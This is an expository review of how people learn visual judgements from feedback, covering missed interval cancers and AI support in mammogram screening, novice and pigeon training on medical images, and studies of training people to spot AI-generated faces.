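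Even a late diagnosis doesn't show that the radiologist made a mistake. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, re-examined the mammograms of 158 Dutch women with interval cancers. They judged that 26% of the cancers had been missed at screening through human or technical error. Another 16% did not show up on a mammogram even at diagnosis, and the remaining 58% had left no suspicious sign on the screening mammogram. In a 2026 review of 46 interval cancers, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classified 17% as missed and 41% as invisible at screening. The others had left faint signs that a radiologist might reasonably have passed as normal.

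Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer find it easier to see signs on her old mammogram. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of the share of cancers missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewers know the outcome. Labelling an earlier image "cancer" based on the outcome can therefore mislead a reader if the image showed no visible sign of it, because the reader may start to flag harmless features.

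### Reading more, audits and test sets

Practice alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Peeters and colleagues found that missed cancers did not become less common over ten years of the Nijmegen programme, but there were only about 41 in total, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected. The older radiologists in the AHRQ summary raised fewer false alarms, which could reflect either greater skill or a higher threshold for calling an image abnormal. The studies of half-second judgements gave conflicting results on whether a reader's caseload matters.

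American regulators focused first on the technical side of mammography, which became more consistent under rules in force since 1994. Attention was shifting to the people who read the images by 2005, when the National Academies published *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards*.

Auditing individual readers is difficult because they encounter so few cancers. Suppose a British reader encounters 44 cancers in a year and catches 75% of them. The margin of error on that figure is about 13 percentage points, so one year's audit cannot reliably distinguish a reader who catches 70% from one who catches 80%. An American radiologist reading only the legal minimum number of scans would need about 25 years to encounter 44 cancers.

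Test sets get around the shortage of cancers in routine screening. Britain's breast screening readers take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, in which they report on sets of difficult mammograms whose outcomes are known. They then see the right answers and how their results compare with those of other readers. In an afternoon, they get the kind of feedback that takes years to arrive in the clinic. The scheme is much like the album of rare types that Biederman and Shiffrar proposed for chick sexers.

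Showing that such schemes reduce misses at work is harder. A reader's scores could rise because the reader has become used to the test. The test sets also contain a higher proportion of cancers than routine screening does, and the Boston experiment suggests that readers search differently when they expect cancers. A convincing trial would assign some readers to the scheme and others to ordinary practice and count interval cancers, but these are so rare that the trial would need many readers and several years.

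Evans and colleagues point out that hospitals could use their method as an audit by routinely inserting cases with known outcomes into the normal workflow. This would measure readers' performance under real conditions, and the hospital could tell readers immediately about any cancer they had missed. Setting this up was laborious in the experiment because staff had to invent patient records and prevent any official report on the inserted cases.

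### What AI readers find

AI systems that read mammograms can also help uncover missed findings. The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram and marked suspicious places. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to Sánchez.

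| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so the gain did not come just from a lower threshold for recalling women. Standard reading had evidently been missing detectable cancers. But the benefit looks smaller when measured by interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. With about 53,000 women in each group, the AI-supported group had roughly 74 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be chance, since the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

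Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Readers might have found some of them then, and others might never have caused harm. These cancers also inflate the improvement in the third row, because the share found at screening would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers treated. It is also the only randomised trial that has shown increased detection, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

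Researchers have also run AI systems on old mammograms that radiologists had cleared. A review from the University of California, Los Angeles, described in Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026), found that the systems picked up from 5% to 78% of the interval cancers that had left subtle signs. Results vary partly because studies count different things as a detection. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, about 45% of Norwegian interval cancers had received the highest suspicion score. But a mammogram can get a high score because of a spot that isn't the cancer. In the review of 46 interval cancers, the AI system marked the true site in 16 and the wrong place in 11.

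A radiologist can also dismiss a correct warning. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* replaced the second human reader with an AI system for 50,000 women whose later outcomes were known, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They corrected many of the system's false alarms but also overruled it for some women who later had interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening. The readers could not know at the time which warnings were correct. In the larger set of NHS records, two human readers had found 40 cancers that a human paired with AI would have missed.

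Britain is now running a larger trial, which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. A specialist will still look at every mammogram. Radiologists who rely on AI may get out of practice. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the decline.

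AI can also reveal misses sooner if doctors follow up its warnings with a better scan. In another Swedish trial, reported by UA.News' *Sweden*, an AI system examined the mammograms of 59,810 women whom screening had cleared and rated 7.6% of them as high risk. The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these high-risk women to an offer of an MRI scan or to ordinary screening. Over the next 27 months, there were 26 late-detected cancers per 1,000 women in the ordinary screening group and five per 1,000 in the group offered MRI. The scans were meant to help the patients, but they could also show radiologists whether women they had cleared had cancer, while the radiologists might still remember the mammograms.

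## Training novices on medical images by right-or-wrong feedback

Radiologists find out so little about the mammograms they pass as normal that feedback at work cannot easily explain their skill. With an archive of old images whose outcomes are known, a computer can show the right answer after every image. Several research teams have used such archives to train people with no medical background, and one team trained pigeons. These experiments are the most direct tests of training by right-or-wrong feedback alone, although many also showed learners where the abnormality was.

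### Nine sessions of mammograms

In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) tried to teach 15 adults to form the impression that radiologists get from a half-second look at a mammogram. Each person judged 720 mammograms of single breasts in each of nine online sessions, for a total of 6,480 in about nine hours. At first a mammogram stayed on the screen for up to two and a half seconds. The limit shortened as people answered faster, and by the fourth session it was close to half a second.

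After viewing each mammogram, the learner rated it on a slider from 0 (normal) to 100 (abnormal). The screen then showed in green or red whether the rating was correct, and whether the breast was normal or abnormal. Nobody told the learners where a cancer was or what one looked like.

Every block of 180 mammograms contained 72 that were normal, 54 that showed a cancer, and 54 that counted as abnormal but had no visible sign of disease. The last group showed either the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in her other breast, or a breast one to six years before a cancer became visible. Learners took the same test before training, straight after it and 7 to 10 days later. The test used 200 mammograms that they never saw in training, each shown for half a second without feedback.

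| | Before training | After training | 7–10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.274 | 0.378 | 0.255 |
| Correct answers, unbiased reader, equal mix | 55.4% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| AUC | 0.582 | 0.589 | 0.568 |
| Response bias | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Implied hit rate | 57% | 71% | 66% |
| Implied false alarm rate | 46% | 57% | 56% |

The rise in d′ amounts to about two percentage points and was not statistically reliable, since differences this large between the three tests would occur by chance about one time in 13. Response bias changed more clearly. After training, 14 of the 15 learners were more inclined to answer "abnormal", so they caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. The final hit and false alarm rates give a score of about 60% on a test in which 60% of the images were abnormal, the same as calling every image abnormal would.

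Raat and colleagues suggest that learners may have taken missed cancers more seriously than false alarms, or that a bias like this is normal early in perceptual learning. A simpler explanation is that 60% of the mammograms were abnormal in training, too. A learner who can barely tell the categories apart gets the most answers right by usually giving the more common one. With a d′ of 0.38, the best policy would have been to call about 86% of the images abnormal, so the feedback rewarded the bias that the learners developed.

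The AUC gives further reason to doubt the small gain in d′. If the two bell curves have equal width, the rise in d′ should have raised the AUC by about 0.028, but the AUC rose by only 0.007. Raat and colleagues consider the AUC less informative here because they had told people to treat 50 as the dividing line. However, the AUC is useful here because it does not depend on the cut-off, which moved a long way and may have produced some of the gain in d′.

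### Learners and non-learners

Raat and colleagues then divided the group by progress during training. Nine people whose d′ tended to rise over the nine sessions became "learners", and six whose d′ tended to fall became "non-learners". On the tests, the learners' d′ rose by 0.21, to 0.43. This gain was statistically reliable and corresponds to a rise from about 54% to 59% correct. By the last test, their d′ was only 0.07 above its starting point.

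This result warrants caution because the researchers selected people who had improved and then found that they had improved. Even if the training did nothing, each person's d′ would rise or fall by chance, and it would rise in nine or more of 15 people about 30% of the time.

The researchers checked for this problem by simulating 1,000 groups of people who answered at random. The simulated "learners" showed no gain on the tests, because luck in the training sessions did not carry over. But the simulation did not account for people having good and bad days. The first test took place on the same day as the first training session, and the second test on the same day as the last, so someone who was tired on the first day and alert on the last would look like a learner in both the training and the tests.

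The averages also show that the non-learners did not start out worse. The whole group's figures imply that these six began with a d′ of about 0.35 and ended at about 0.30, while the learners began at about 0.22. Some people may be better at learning this task, but the evidence would be much stronger if the researchers had identified them in advance.

After training, the learners had a d′ of 0.57 on mammograms with no visible cancer, close to the 0.59 that radiologists had scored on the breast opposite the cancer in an earlier experiment. The learners' average over all types was 0.43, so they must have done worse on visible cancers, at about 0.36. Radiologists do better on visible cancers. One possible explanation is that the learners picked up a difference between hospitals or machines. Half of the test images with no visible cancer, the ones taken before the cancer appeared, came from a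 hospital in York, while the normal mammograms came from a separate research database.

Raat and colleagues also gave the test images to a neural network built to detect breast cancer. One version performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.51. A second version, which also examined small patches of the image, reached 0.68, slightly above the learners, whose d′ of 0.57 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. Raat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such networks do not yet match people on these difficult cases.

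The gain faded within days, so Raat and colleagues argue that learners had tuned their vision to the texture of breast tissue rather than learned a rule such as "look for bright specks", which should have been easier to remember. They connect this with the finding that radiologists' first impressions depend on how many cases they read each year. But a score that rose partly by luck would also fall back on the next test. The learners' bias towards answering "abnormal" lasted much better than their gain in accuracy.

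### Learning to find visible cancers

Novices did far better in an experiment with visible cancers and unlimited viewing time. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers to detect*, borrowed the term "deep learning" from AI for a simple procedure. People looked at a mammogram and pressed a button to report cancer or no cancer. They heard a sound if they were right and nothing if they were wrong.

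Half of the mammograms showed cancer, either a mass or a cluster of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits). The other half were benign but had looked suspicious enough for a clinic to recall the woman. Training continued until the learner reached a d′ of at least 1.35 (about 75% correct) in three consecutive blocks of 48 mammograms on the same day. The final test used images not used in training.

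All 14 people who finished the main experiment reached the standard. They needed an average of 24.7 blocks, or about 1,190 mammograms, which is about 600 breasts because each was shown from two angles. The slowest learner needed more than three times as many blocks as the fastest. At best, the training produced a d′ of 2.5 to 3, or roughly 90% correct.

The success rate was perfect partly because training ended only when people reached the standard. Three others dropped out before reaching it. The final d′ is also higher than the 1.8 that radiologists in Boston scored in the laboratory, mainly because of the choice of images. Hegdé used only large, distinct abnormalities and describes them as among the easiest breast cancers to recognise.

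The learners' eye movements are good evidence that they learned something about cancer. Before training, they looked mostly at bright, conspicuous parts of the breast and seldom at the abnormality. After training, they took less time and tended to be looking at the abnormality just before they answered. Three of them also had to click on the cancer, and their clicks moved closer to it. They would have had no reason to look at the abnormality if they had learned only to recognise images from a particular scanner.

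Hegdé describes in detail the progress of one learner, whose false alarms fell before their hits rose. This person apparently began by calling any bright patch a cancer, learned that most bright patches were harmless, and only then learned what a cancer looked like.

Horsey argued that in chick sexing a teacher has to direct the learner's attention to a small feature in a complicated image. Hegdé's learners found the relevant feature themselves, but they needed hundreds of images to do it.

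### Why a visible cancer is easier to learn

Feedback is most informative when the right cue nearly always gives the right answer. Suppose a learner tries one cue on an equal mix of normal and abnormal images and uses the feedback to count how often it is right. A useless cue is right about half the time. The next table shows roughly how many images the learner needs before a useful cue's accuracy differs from a useless one's by two standard errors, the usual threshold for a reliable difference.

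| Strength of the cue | How often it agrees with the feedback | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2.5, as for Hegdé's best learners | 89% | Fewer than 10 |
| d′ of 0.59, as for radiologists glimpsing the opposite breast | 62% | About 75 |
| d′ of 0.2, as for radiologists glimpsing mammograms from years earlier | 54% | More than 600 |

These figures overestimate how well a learner would do, because a learner does not know which cue to test and cannot keep an exact count. With the weakest signal, a learner who has found the right cue will still be told "incorrect" nearly half the time, and may well abandon the cue.

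A visible lesion also occupies one place. A learner who suspects that bright specks are a bad sign can look for them in the next image. Learners cannot deliberately check for the texture that carries the weaker signal if they have not noticed it, and nobody knows exactly what that texture is or how to describe it.

The visibility of the cancer is not the whole explanation, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. Raat and colleagues' learners improved little even on visible cancers, despite judging over five times as many mammograms as Hegdé's. They saw each image for about half a second, which left hardly any time to search. Half of the images labelled "abnormal" also showed nothing visibly wrong. A learner who correctly saw no lesion and answered "normal" would be told this was wrong, which could discourage looking for lesions at all.

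People who have trained under easier conditions can sometimes judge images they see only briefly. DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, taught 20 students to recognise four kinds of disease in microscope images of skin. After seeing an image for half a second, the students could then tell normal from abnormal skin better than chance, and could often name the disease. How quickly they had learned to recognise normal skin predicted some parts of this performance, which fits Kundel and Nodine's idea of a template of normal anatomy. But the training highlighted the diseased area after each answer, and some test images had appeared in training, so the experiment does not show what right-or-wrong feedback alone can do.

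### Hip fractures in under an hour

An experiment on hip fractures is often cited as evidence that novices can quickly approach expert accuracy. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trained about 140 people, mostly students, in six groups. Each person judged between 200 and 1,280 X-rays, half of which showed a surgically confirmed fracture. After a mistake, the X-ray reappeared with arrows pointing to any fracture, so participants received more than right-or-wrong feedback.

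In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods in a difficult visual* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023), novices tested before training were right 56% of the time. After training on 1,280 X-rays over two days, a group of novices scored about 90% on new ones, and experts scored 94%. The experts took nearly five seconds per X-ray and the novices took under three during training, so haste may explain some of the remaining gap.

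Chen and colleagues also estimated that their five best novices could match qualified radiologists after 1,121 X-rays, or about 52 minutes of training. They chose these five by their scores on the first half of the final test and measured their accuracy on the second half. This avoids much of the problem with the split into learners and non-learners, because someone who was lucky in the first half would tend to score lower in the second. But the researchers had already excluded nine people who never rose above chance because they judged that these people were not trying, though some of them may have tried and failed to learn.

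Only five radiologists took the test, and it covered only hip fractures. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) point out that the novices scored above chance before any training, which suggests that hip fractures are relatively easy to see. They trained novices on lung tumours instead, over four sessions. Learners saw a normal X-ray beside one with a tumour, picked the abnormal one, clicked on the suspected tumour and then saw where it was. They improved on new X-rays too, but only if the image included both the tumour and some of the tissue around it.

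Chen and colleagues found that showing learners 320 X-rays twice worked about as well as showing them 640 different ones, which halves the number of outcome labels a training set needs. They also found that people who saw 62 difficult X-rays four times did worse on the final test than people who saw 200 ordinary ones once. They conclude that a training set should resemble the images that learners will see at work. However, the difficult set was also much less varied, which may have contributed to the worse result.

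DiGirolamo and colleagues summarise three earlier studies that used less training. Xu and colleagues (2016) showed students 100 skin photographs and told them after each answer whether they were right about melanoma. On new photographs, the false alarm rate fell by 19%. DiGirolamo and colleagues report that d′ also improved, which greater caution alone would not explain. Sowden and colleagues (2000) had novices locate microcalcifications in 60 mammogram images, three times a day for three days, and accuracy rose by 17%. Krasne and colleagues (2013) trained medical students on skin tissue for a median of 15 minutes, and accuracy rose by about 13%.

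The medical students used a computer module that chose each image according to the learner's speed and accuracy. Philip Kellman and Sally Krasne have developed a family of these adaptive modules. The module drops a category once a student has identified it correctly and quickly enough three times in a row. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes the modules as not relying on explicit instructions. They gave no verbal rules, but DiGirolamo and colleagues explain that the skin module highlighted the diseased area after each answer. This taught students where to look without naming any feature.

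### Pigeons

Pigeons cannot follow verbal instructions, so an experiment on them is a particularly strict test of what feedback alone can teach. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues showed pigeons microscope images of breast tissue on a touchscreen. The birds pecked the image several times and then pecked a blue or yellow button to classify it as benign or malignant. A correct answer earned a food pellet. After a wrong answer, the same image came back until the bird got it right.

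Each bird did 144 trials a day on 24 images. After 15 days the researchers added rotated and mirrored versions, to discourage the birds from memorising individual pictures, and continued for another five days. When each bird had completed about 2,880 trials, the researchers mixed in 24 new images and gave food for either answer, so that the birds could not learn the new images during the test. The birds classified them successfully.

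Four other pigeons learned to detect microcalcifications in small regions cut from mammograms, and they also succeeded with new images. This was easier than reading a whole mammogram because the birds had less area to search.

The pigeons failed on a third task, telling benign masses from malignant ones, because they had only memorised the training images and could not classify new ones. Without new test images, the researchers might have mistaken this memorisation for expertise. The STAR aircraft course showed a milder form of the same problem, when students' scores fell on unfamiliar views.

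Hegdé's human learners learned to recognise both masses and microcalcifications, with no clear difference in performance between the two. Besides being human, they had far more varied images to learn from, with over 1,200 mammograms available for training. An animal can earn food by memorising a few dozen pictures, but memorising over a thousand is much harder than learning what the cancers have in common.

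### Adding stated cues to the feedback

Several experiments compared plain feedback with feedback that also points out the abnormality. Hegdé ran a second version in which 11 people saw an outline of the suspicious area after each answer. They reached the required standard after an average of 14.9 blocks, compared with 24.7 with plain feedback. That is about 470 fewer mammograms, and their final performance was also better. Four others also read the radiologist's diagnosis and description. Hegdé reports an average of 10 blocks for these four, but this cannot be right, because the fastest took 9 and the slowest 22, so the average must be at least 12.

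Hegdé treats the comparison as suggestive because people were not assigned to these versions at random and the second version used a sharper screen. A study of appendicitis by Johnston and colleagues (2020) had a similar result. According to Marris and colleagues, novices judged single slices from abdominal CT scans, and those who received only a written "correct" or "incorrect" stayed further behind the experts than those who also saw annotations.

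Marris and colleagues tested annotations on a harder task, grading the amount of fat in a liver from 1 to 7 using ultrasound images. They randomly assigned 200 people to four kinds of training, each with 90 images. After each answer, half saw only the correct grade. The others also saw arrows, circles and short descriptions of three features that radiologists had named, such as the brightness of the lines around blood vessels. Some people in each half learned the features one at a time. All four groups improved by a similar amount, and neither the annotations nor learning the features one at a time made a detectable difference.

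All four groups started with instructions and four example livers of different grades, so even the plain-feedback group did not learn from feedback alone. The experiment may also have been too short to show whether annotations help. About 40% of the livers were grade 2, and always answering "2" without looking at the images would have given an average error of 1.42 grades. After training, the 200 novices had an average error of 1.45. They may have learned little more than which grades were common, with or without annotations. In an earlier experiment, 90 people saw an annotated image at the start and then received 400 trials of plain feedback. Their average error fell from about 1.9 grades to about 1.2, which is better than always answering "2" but much worse than the experts' 0.75.

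Marris and colleagues suggest that pointing helps when there is a single target to find, such as an appendix, but helps less when the answer depends on several features that vary by degree. This matches Rosedahl and colleagues' finding that a stated rule did not help with multiple-feature categories. When Marris and colleagues questioned the radiologists further, they learned that the useful cues changed from one image to the next. For example, an expert might notice that the ultrasound machine's gain was too high and then discount the brightness of the tissue. The three features on the list did not capture this reasoning.

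To teach cues, an instructor has to know them. Alexander, Waite and colleagues write in *What do radiologists look for?* (2020) that the precise features expert radiologists use are still unknown. Instructors can instead show novices where experts look, which does not require the experts to explain why. Marris and colleagues mention this approach but did not test it.

### Doses, gains and retention

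The table compares the main experiments. A dash marks a figure missing from the summaries of the older studies by Chen, DiGirolamo, Marris and their colleagues.

| Task | Source | Answers with feedback | Result | New images in the test | Retention | Abnormal area shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gist of cancer in mammograms | Raat and colleagues | 6,480 | 55.4% to 57.5% correct | Yes | Gain gone after 7–10 days | No |
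| Visible cancers in mammograms | Hegdé, main experiment | About 1,190 on average | d′ of at least 1.35 by the end of training | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Melanoma | Xu and colleagues | 100 | False alarms down 19% | Yes | – | No |
| Breast tissue, pigeons | Levenson and colleagues | About 2,880 | Birds could sort new images | Yes | Tested only during continued training | No |
| Fatty liver, four sessions | Marris and colleagues | 400 | Average error of 1.9 grades cut to 1.2 | Yes | Not tested | Only in a short first lesson |
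| Hip fractures | Chen and colleagues | 200–1,280 | 56% to about 90% correct with the largest dose | Yes | Not tested | Yes, after mistakes |
| Appendicitis | Johnston and colleagues | A few hours of training | About 80% correct | Yes | – | In some groups |
| Skin tissue | Krasne and colleagues | About 15 minutes of training | Accuracy up 13% | – | – | Yes |
| Microcalcifications | Sowden and colleagues | 540 | Accuracy up 17% | – | – | The task was to locate them |

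The number of answers learners gave did not reliably predict how much they improved. The largest number of answers produced the smallest improvement, because the signal in the images was weak and learners had little time to look. When the abnormalities were visible, learners improved greatly on new images after several hundred to about a thousand answers. But at least half of the images were abnormal in the experiments with mammograms, hip fractures and pigeons, so these results do not show how well the learners would find rare abnormalities.

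The largest gap in this evidence is how long the skill lasts. The teams of Hegdé, Chen and Marris all tested people on the last day of training. Marris and colleagues' learners had breaks of one to five days between sessions and made smaller errors at the end of the second session than at the end of the first, so some of the skill probably lasted a few days. Marris and colleagues also cite an experiment by Frank and colleagues (2020) in which novices searched mammograms for a lesion or a cluster of microcalcifications. Those who saw the target's location after answering retained more of what they had learned.

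## Training people to recognise AI-generated images

Labelled examples of AI-generated images are very easy to produce, because a researcher who generates an image knows at once that it is fake, whereas a radiologist may wait years to learn whether a mammogram was normal. But the examples go out of date, because each new image generator can leave different signs that an image is fake.

Most experiments have used faces from StyleGAN, a family of generators developed at the chip company Nvidia. In these generators, one neural network makes faces and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Whenever the second succeeds, the first adjusts. StyleGAN2 dates from 2020 and StyleGAN3 from 2021. Many newer tools instead use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

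### How well untrained people do

People's accuracy in recent studies ranges from worse than guessing to fairly good, depending on the images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort real photographs from images made with Midjourney, and they were right 54% of the time. Pavão deliberately picked difficult images. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people a StyleGAN3 face beside a real one and asked which was fake. Ordinary viewers chose correctly only 42% of the time. In *Discriminating between Real and AI-Generated Faces*, Pagan-Maldonado, Muntunga and Duffy (2026) report average accuracy of 65% for 400 people who judged StyleGAN faces.

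In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) used faces from two generators in the same test, and people found one generator's faces much easier to detect than the other's.

| Generator | Correct answers (chance: 50%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 42% | Gray and colleagues |
| StyleGAN2 | 52% | Rehman and colleagues |
| Midjourney | 54% | Pavão |
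| StyleGAN | 65% | Pagan-Maldonado and colleagues |
| A diffusion model available in 2024 | 84% | Rehman and colleagues |

The figures for Rehman and colleagues weight real faces and that generator's faces equally. Each figure is based on only four AI faces, so the gap may be partly due to the particular pictures used.

People who saw no difference would average 50%, so viewers who scored 42% must have noticed something and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A generator trained on many photographs tends to produce faces close to the average, which look familiar and therefore real. Researchers call this AI hyperrealism, and it seems to apply mainly to white faces. When Gray and colleagues showed one face at a time, ordinary viewers had a d′ of −0.49. Reversing every answer would have given them a d′ of 0.49, enough for an unbiased viewer to get about 60% right.

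Kramer, Jones and colleagues found in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) that people can mistake AI-generated images for real photographs even when they know the person shown. Most people also overestimate their ability to spot AI faces, according to the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), which describes a test of 125 people.

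### Lessons that combine artefacts with feedback

An influential early experiment, reported in Nightingale and Farid's *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), tested whether people could tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones. The 315 untrained participants each judged 128 faces from a set of 800 and got 48% right, according to ZME Science (2022). Another 219 people first had a short lesson on artefacts, the visible mistakes that generators leave, and learned after each face whether they had been right. They got 59% right.

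The extra 11 points could have come from the lesson, the feedback or both, because no group had the lesson without feedback. Gray and colleagues describe feedback as part of the training, as do Rehman and colleagues, but the account by Chen, Seo and colleagues in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* could mean that the untrained group received it too. In that case, the lesson alone would explain the difference. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways.

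Chen, Seo and colleagues report that accuracy did not rise over the session, and they infer that the feedback had little effect. But 128 faces may have been too few. If a viewer's general impression were right 48% of the time, it would take about 2,500 faces to show reliably that the impression was misleading, by the same rough calculation as for the mammogram cues. Feedback might also have helped with the first few faces, by confirming what an artefact looks like, and added little after that.

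Gray and colleagues also combined the two methods in a lesson lasting about five minutes. People saw six StyleGAN3 faces with captions that pointed out a flaw, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten more faces with feedback and looked at the six captioned faces again. Some participants were "super-recognisers", who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. Separate groups of 61 to 76 people took each version of the test.

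| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers: AI faces caught | 31% | 51% |
| Ordinary viewers: d′ | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Ordinary viewers: correct with two faces side by side | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers: AI faces caught | 41% | 64% |
| Super-recognisers: d′ | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Super-recognisers: correct with two faces side by side | 54% | 64% |

After training, ordinary viewers called about half of the AI faces fake. Their average d′ and response bias imply that they called about half of the real faces fake too. The lesson had stopped them from being misled, but they still couldn't tell AI faces from real ones. Super-recognisers ended clearly above chance. The lesson helped both groups by a similar amount, so Gray and colleagues think super-recognisers had not already been relying on artefacts.

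The side-by-side test is a useful check because one of the two faces is always fake, so being more suspicious doesn't help. In that test, training raised ordinary viewers' accuracy by more than ten points on only 30 of the 80 pairs, and lowered it on 28. With single faces, training raised accuracy by that much on 47 of the 80 AI faces and lowered it on nine. Some of the apparent gain on single faces therefore came from viewers being more willing to answer "fake".

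Ten answers with feedback are unlikely to have taught people much. Even with a d′ of −0.49, a viewer would need about 100 such answers to establish that their first impressions were misleading. Most of the gain probably came from telling people which artefacts to look for. Trained viewers also looked longer (3.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.6), but this may not explain the gain, because a slower group of untrained viewers did no better than a faster untrained group. Gray and colleagues did not retest anyone later.

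### Better judgement or more suspicion

Rehman and colleagues tested a lesson that gave no feedback. Halfway through a test of 32 faces, 95 people learned to inspect a face region by region and saw examples of artefacts. Another 89 people could take a five-minute break instead.

| | StyleGAN2 faces caught | Diffusion faces caught | Real faces called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 25% | 89% | 22% |
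| After the lesson | 63% | 95% | 37% |
| Other group, after the break | 24% | 93% | 22% |

Overall accuracy rose from 67% to 71%, which was not reliably better than the other group's 68%. For StyleGAN2 faces, d′ calculated from the group averages rose from about 0.1 to 0.7, so people got better at recognising them. For diffusion faces, it stayed at about 2.0. Greater suspicion can entirely explain why people caught more diffusion faces, although there was little room for improvement and each half included only four faces of each kind.

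When most pictures are real, greater suspicion can add more false alarms than correct detections. If 50 of 1,000 profile photographs were made with StyleGAN2, then at these rates people who had taken the lesson would catch about 19 more of the fakes than people who had not, but would wrongly doubt about 140 more photographs of real people.

The choice of examples may help to prevent this. Chen, Seo and colleagues gave 237 people one of three lessons. The first described artefacts in AI faces. The second showed three real faces and then an AI face presented as if made from them, without naming any cue. The third combined the two. All three lessons improved detection, though the study had no untrained group for comparison. When people took a second lesson, those who studied only artefacts tended to get worse at recognising real faces, unlike the others. The researchers suggest that seeing faces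 known to be real kept people from calling everything fake.

A lesson on artefacts can also make people less suspicious of real photographs. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) tested analysts on images from current diffusion models. At first they did about as well as the general public. After brief training they were better at telling real images from generated ones and wrongly rejected fewer real photographs, though some images remained much harder than others.

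### Correcting a misleading impression

People often misinterpret visual cues, so a teacher can tell them to reverse their interpretation. Researchers at the University of Southampton used this idea in a 15-to-20-minute course called DISCERN-AI. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), learners are told that a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face is more likely to be AI-generated, and that a memorable or quirky one is more likely to be real. They also learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which do not help tell real faces from AI-generated ones. The course also includes practice in learning from examples.

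*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on the course, with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. People scored below chance without training and above chance with it, as the hit rate rose and the false alarm rate fell. In two of the experiments, people took a shortened course and were still above chance 20 days later. Raat and colleagues' novices, by contrast, lost their small gain on mammograms within 7 to 10 days. A rule such as "perfect proportions are suspicious" is probably easier to remember than the texture of breast tissue.

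People did not use all the information in these cues, though. Computer models trained on the same cues reached 94% accuracy, better than the human trainees.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) gave less explicit guidance. They drew people's attention to six qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness, without telling them how to use these to judge a face. Learners may have had some hints, since a co-author says in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that the team alerts people to differences such as AI faces looking less emotional. The method therefore falls between naming a cue and leaving learners to find it.

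All 45 people improved on faces they had not seen in training, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. If that figure covers both real and AI faces, reversing their answers could not have achieved this, because someone who starts at 45% would rise only to 55%, far short of 90%. Practice at the test does not explain the gain either, because the researchers checked for it with a group who took the test twice without training. A team in Canada also repeated the result online.

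### Feedback without any cues

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) came closest to isolating the effect of feedback, in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons. In one lesson, people judged images over several rounds and found out each time whether they were right, with no advice on what to look for. The other four described in words the errors common in AI-generated images, illustrated them, turned the search for them into a game, or explained how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 images, and a different set two weeks later.

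The lessons improved people's recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making them more suspicious of real images. The 13-point gain was the best result of any lesson, so feedback alone may have achieved less. Chen, Seo and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring in which immediate feedback improved the detection of AI-generated faces, though the generators used are now old.

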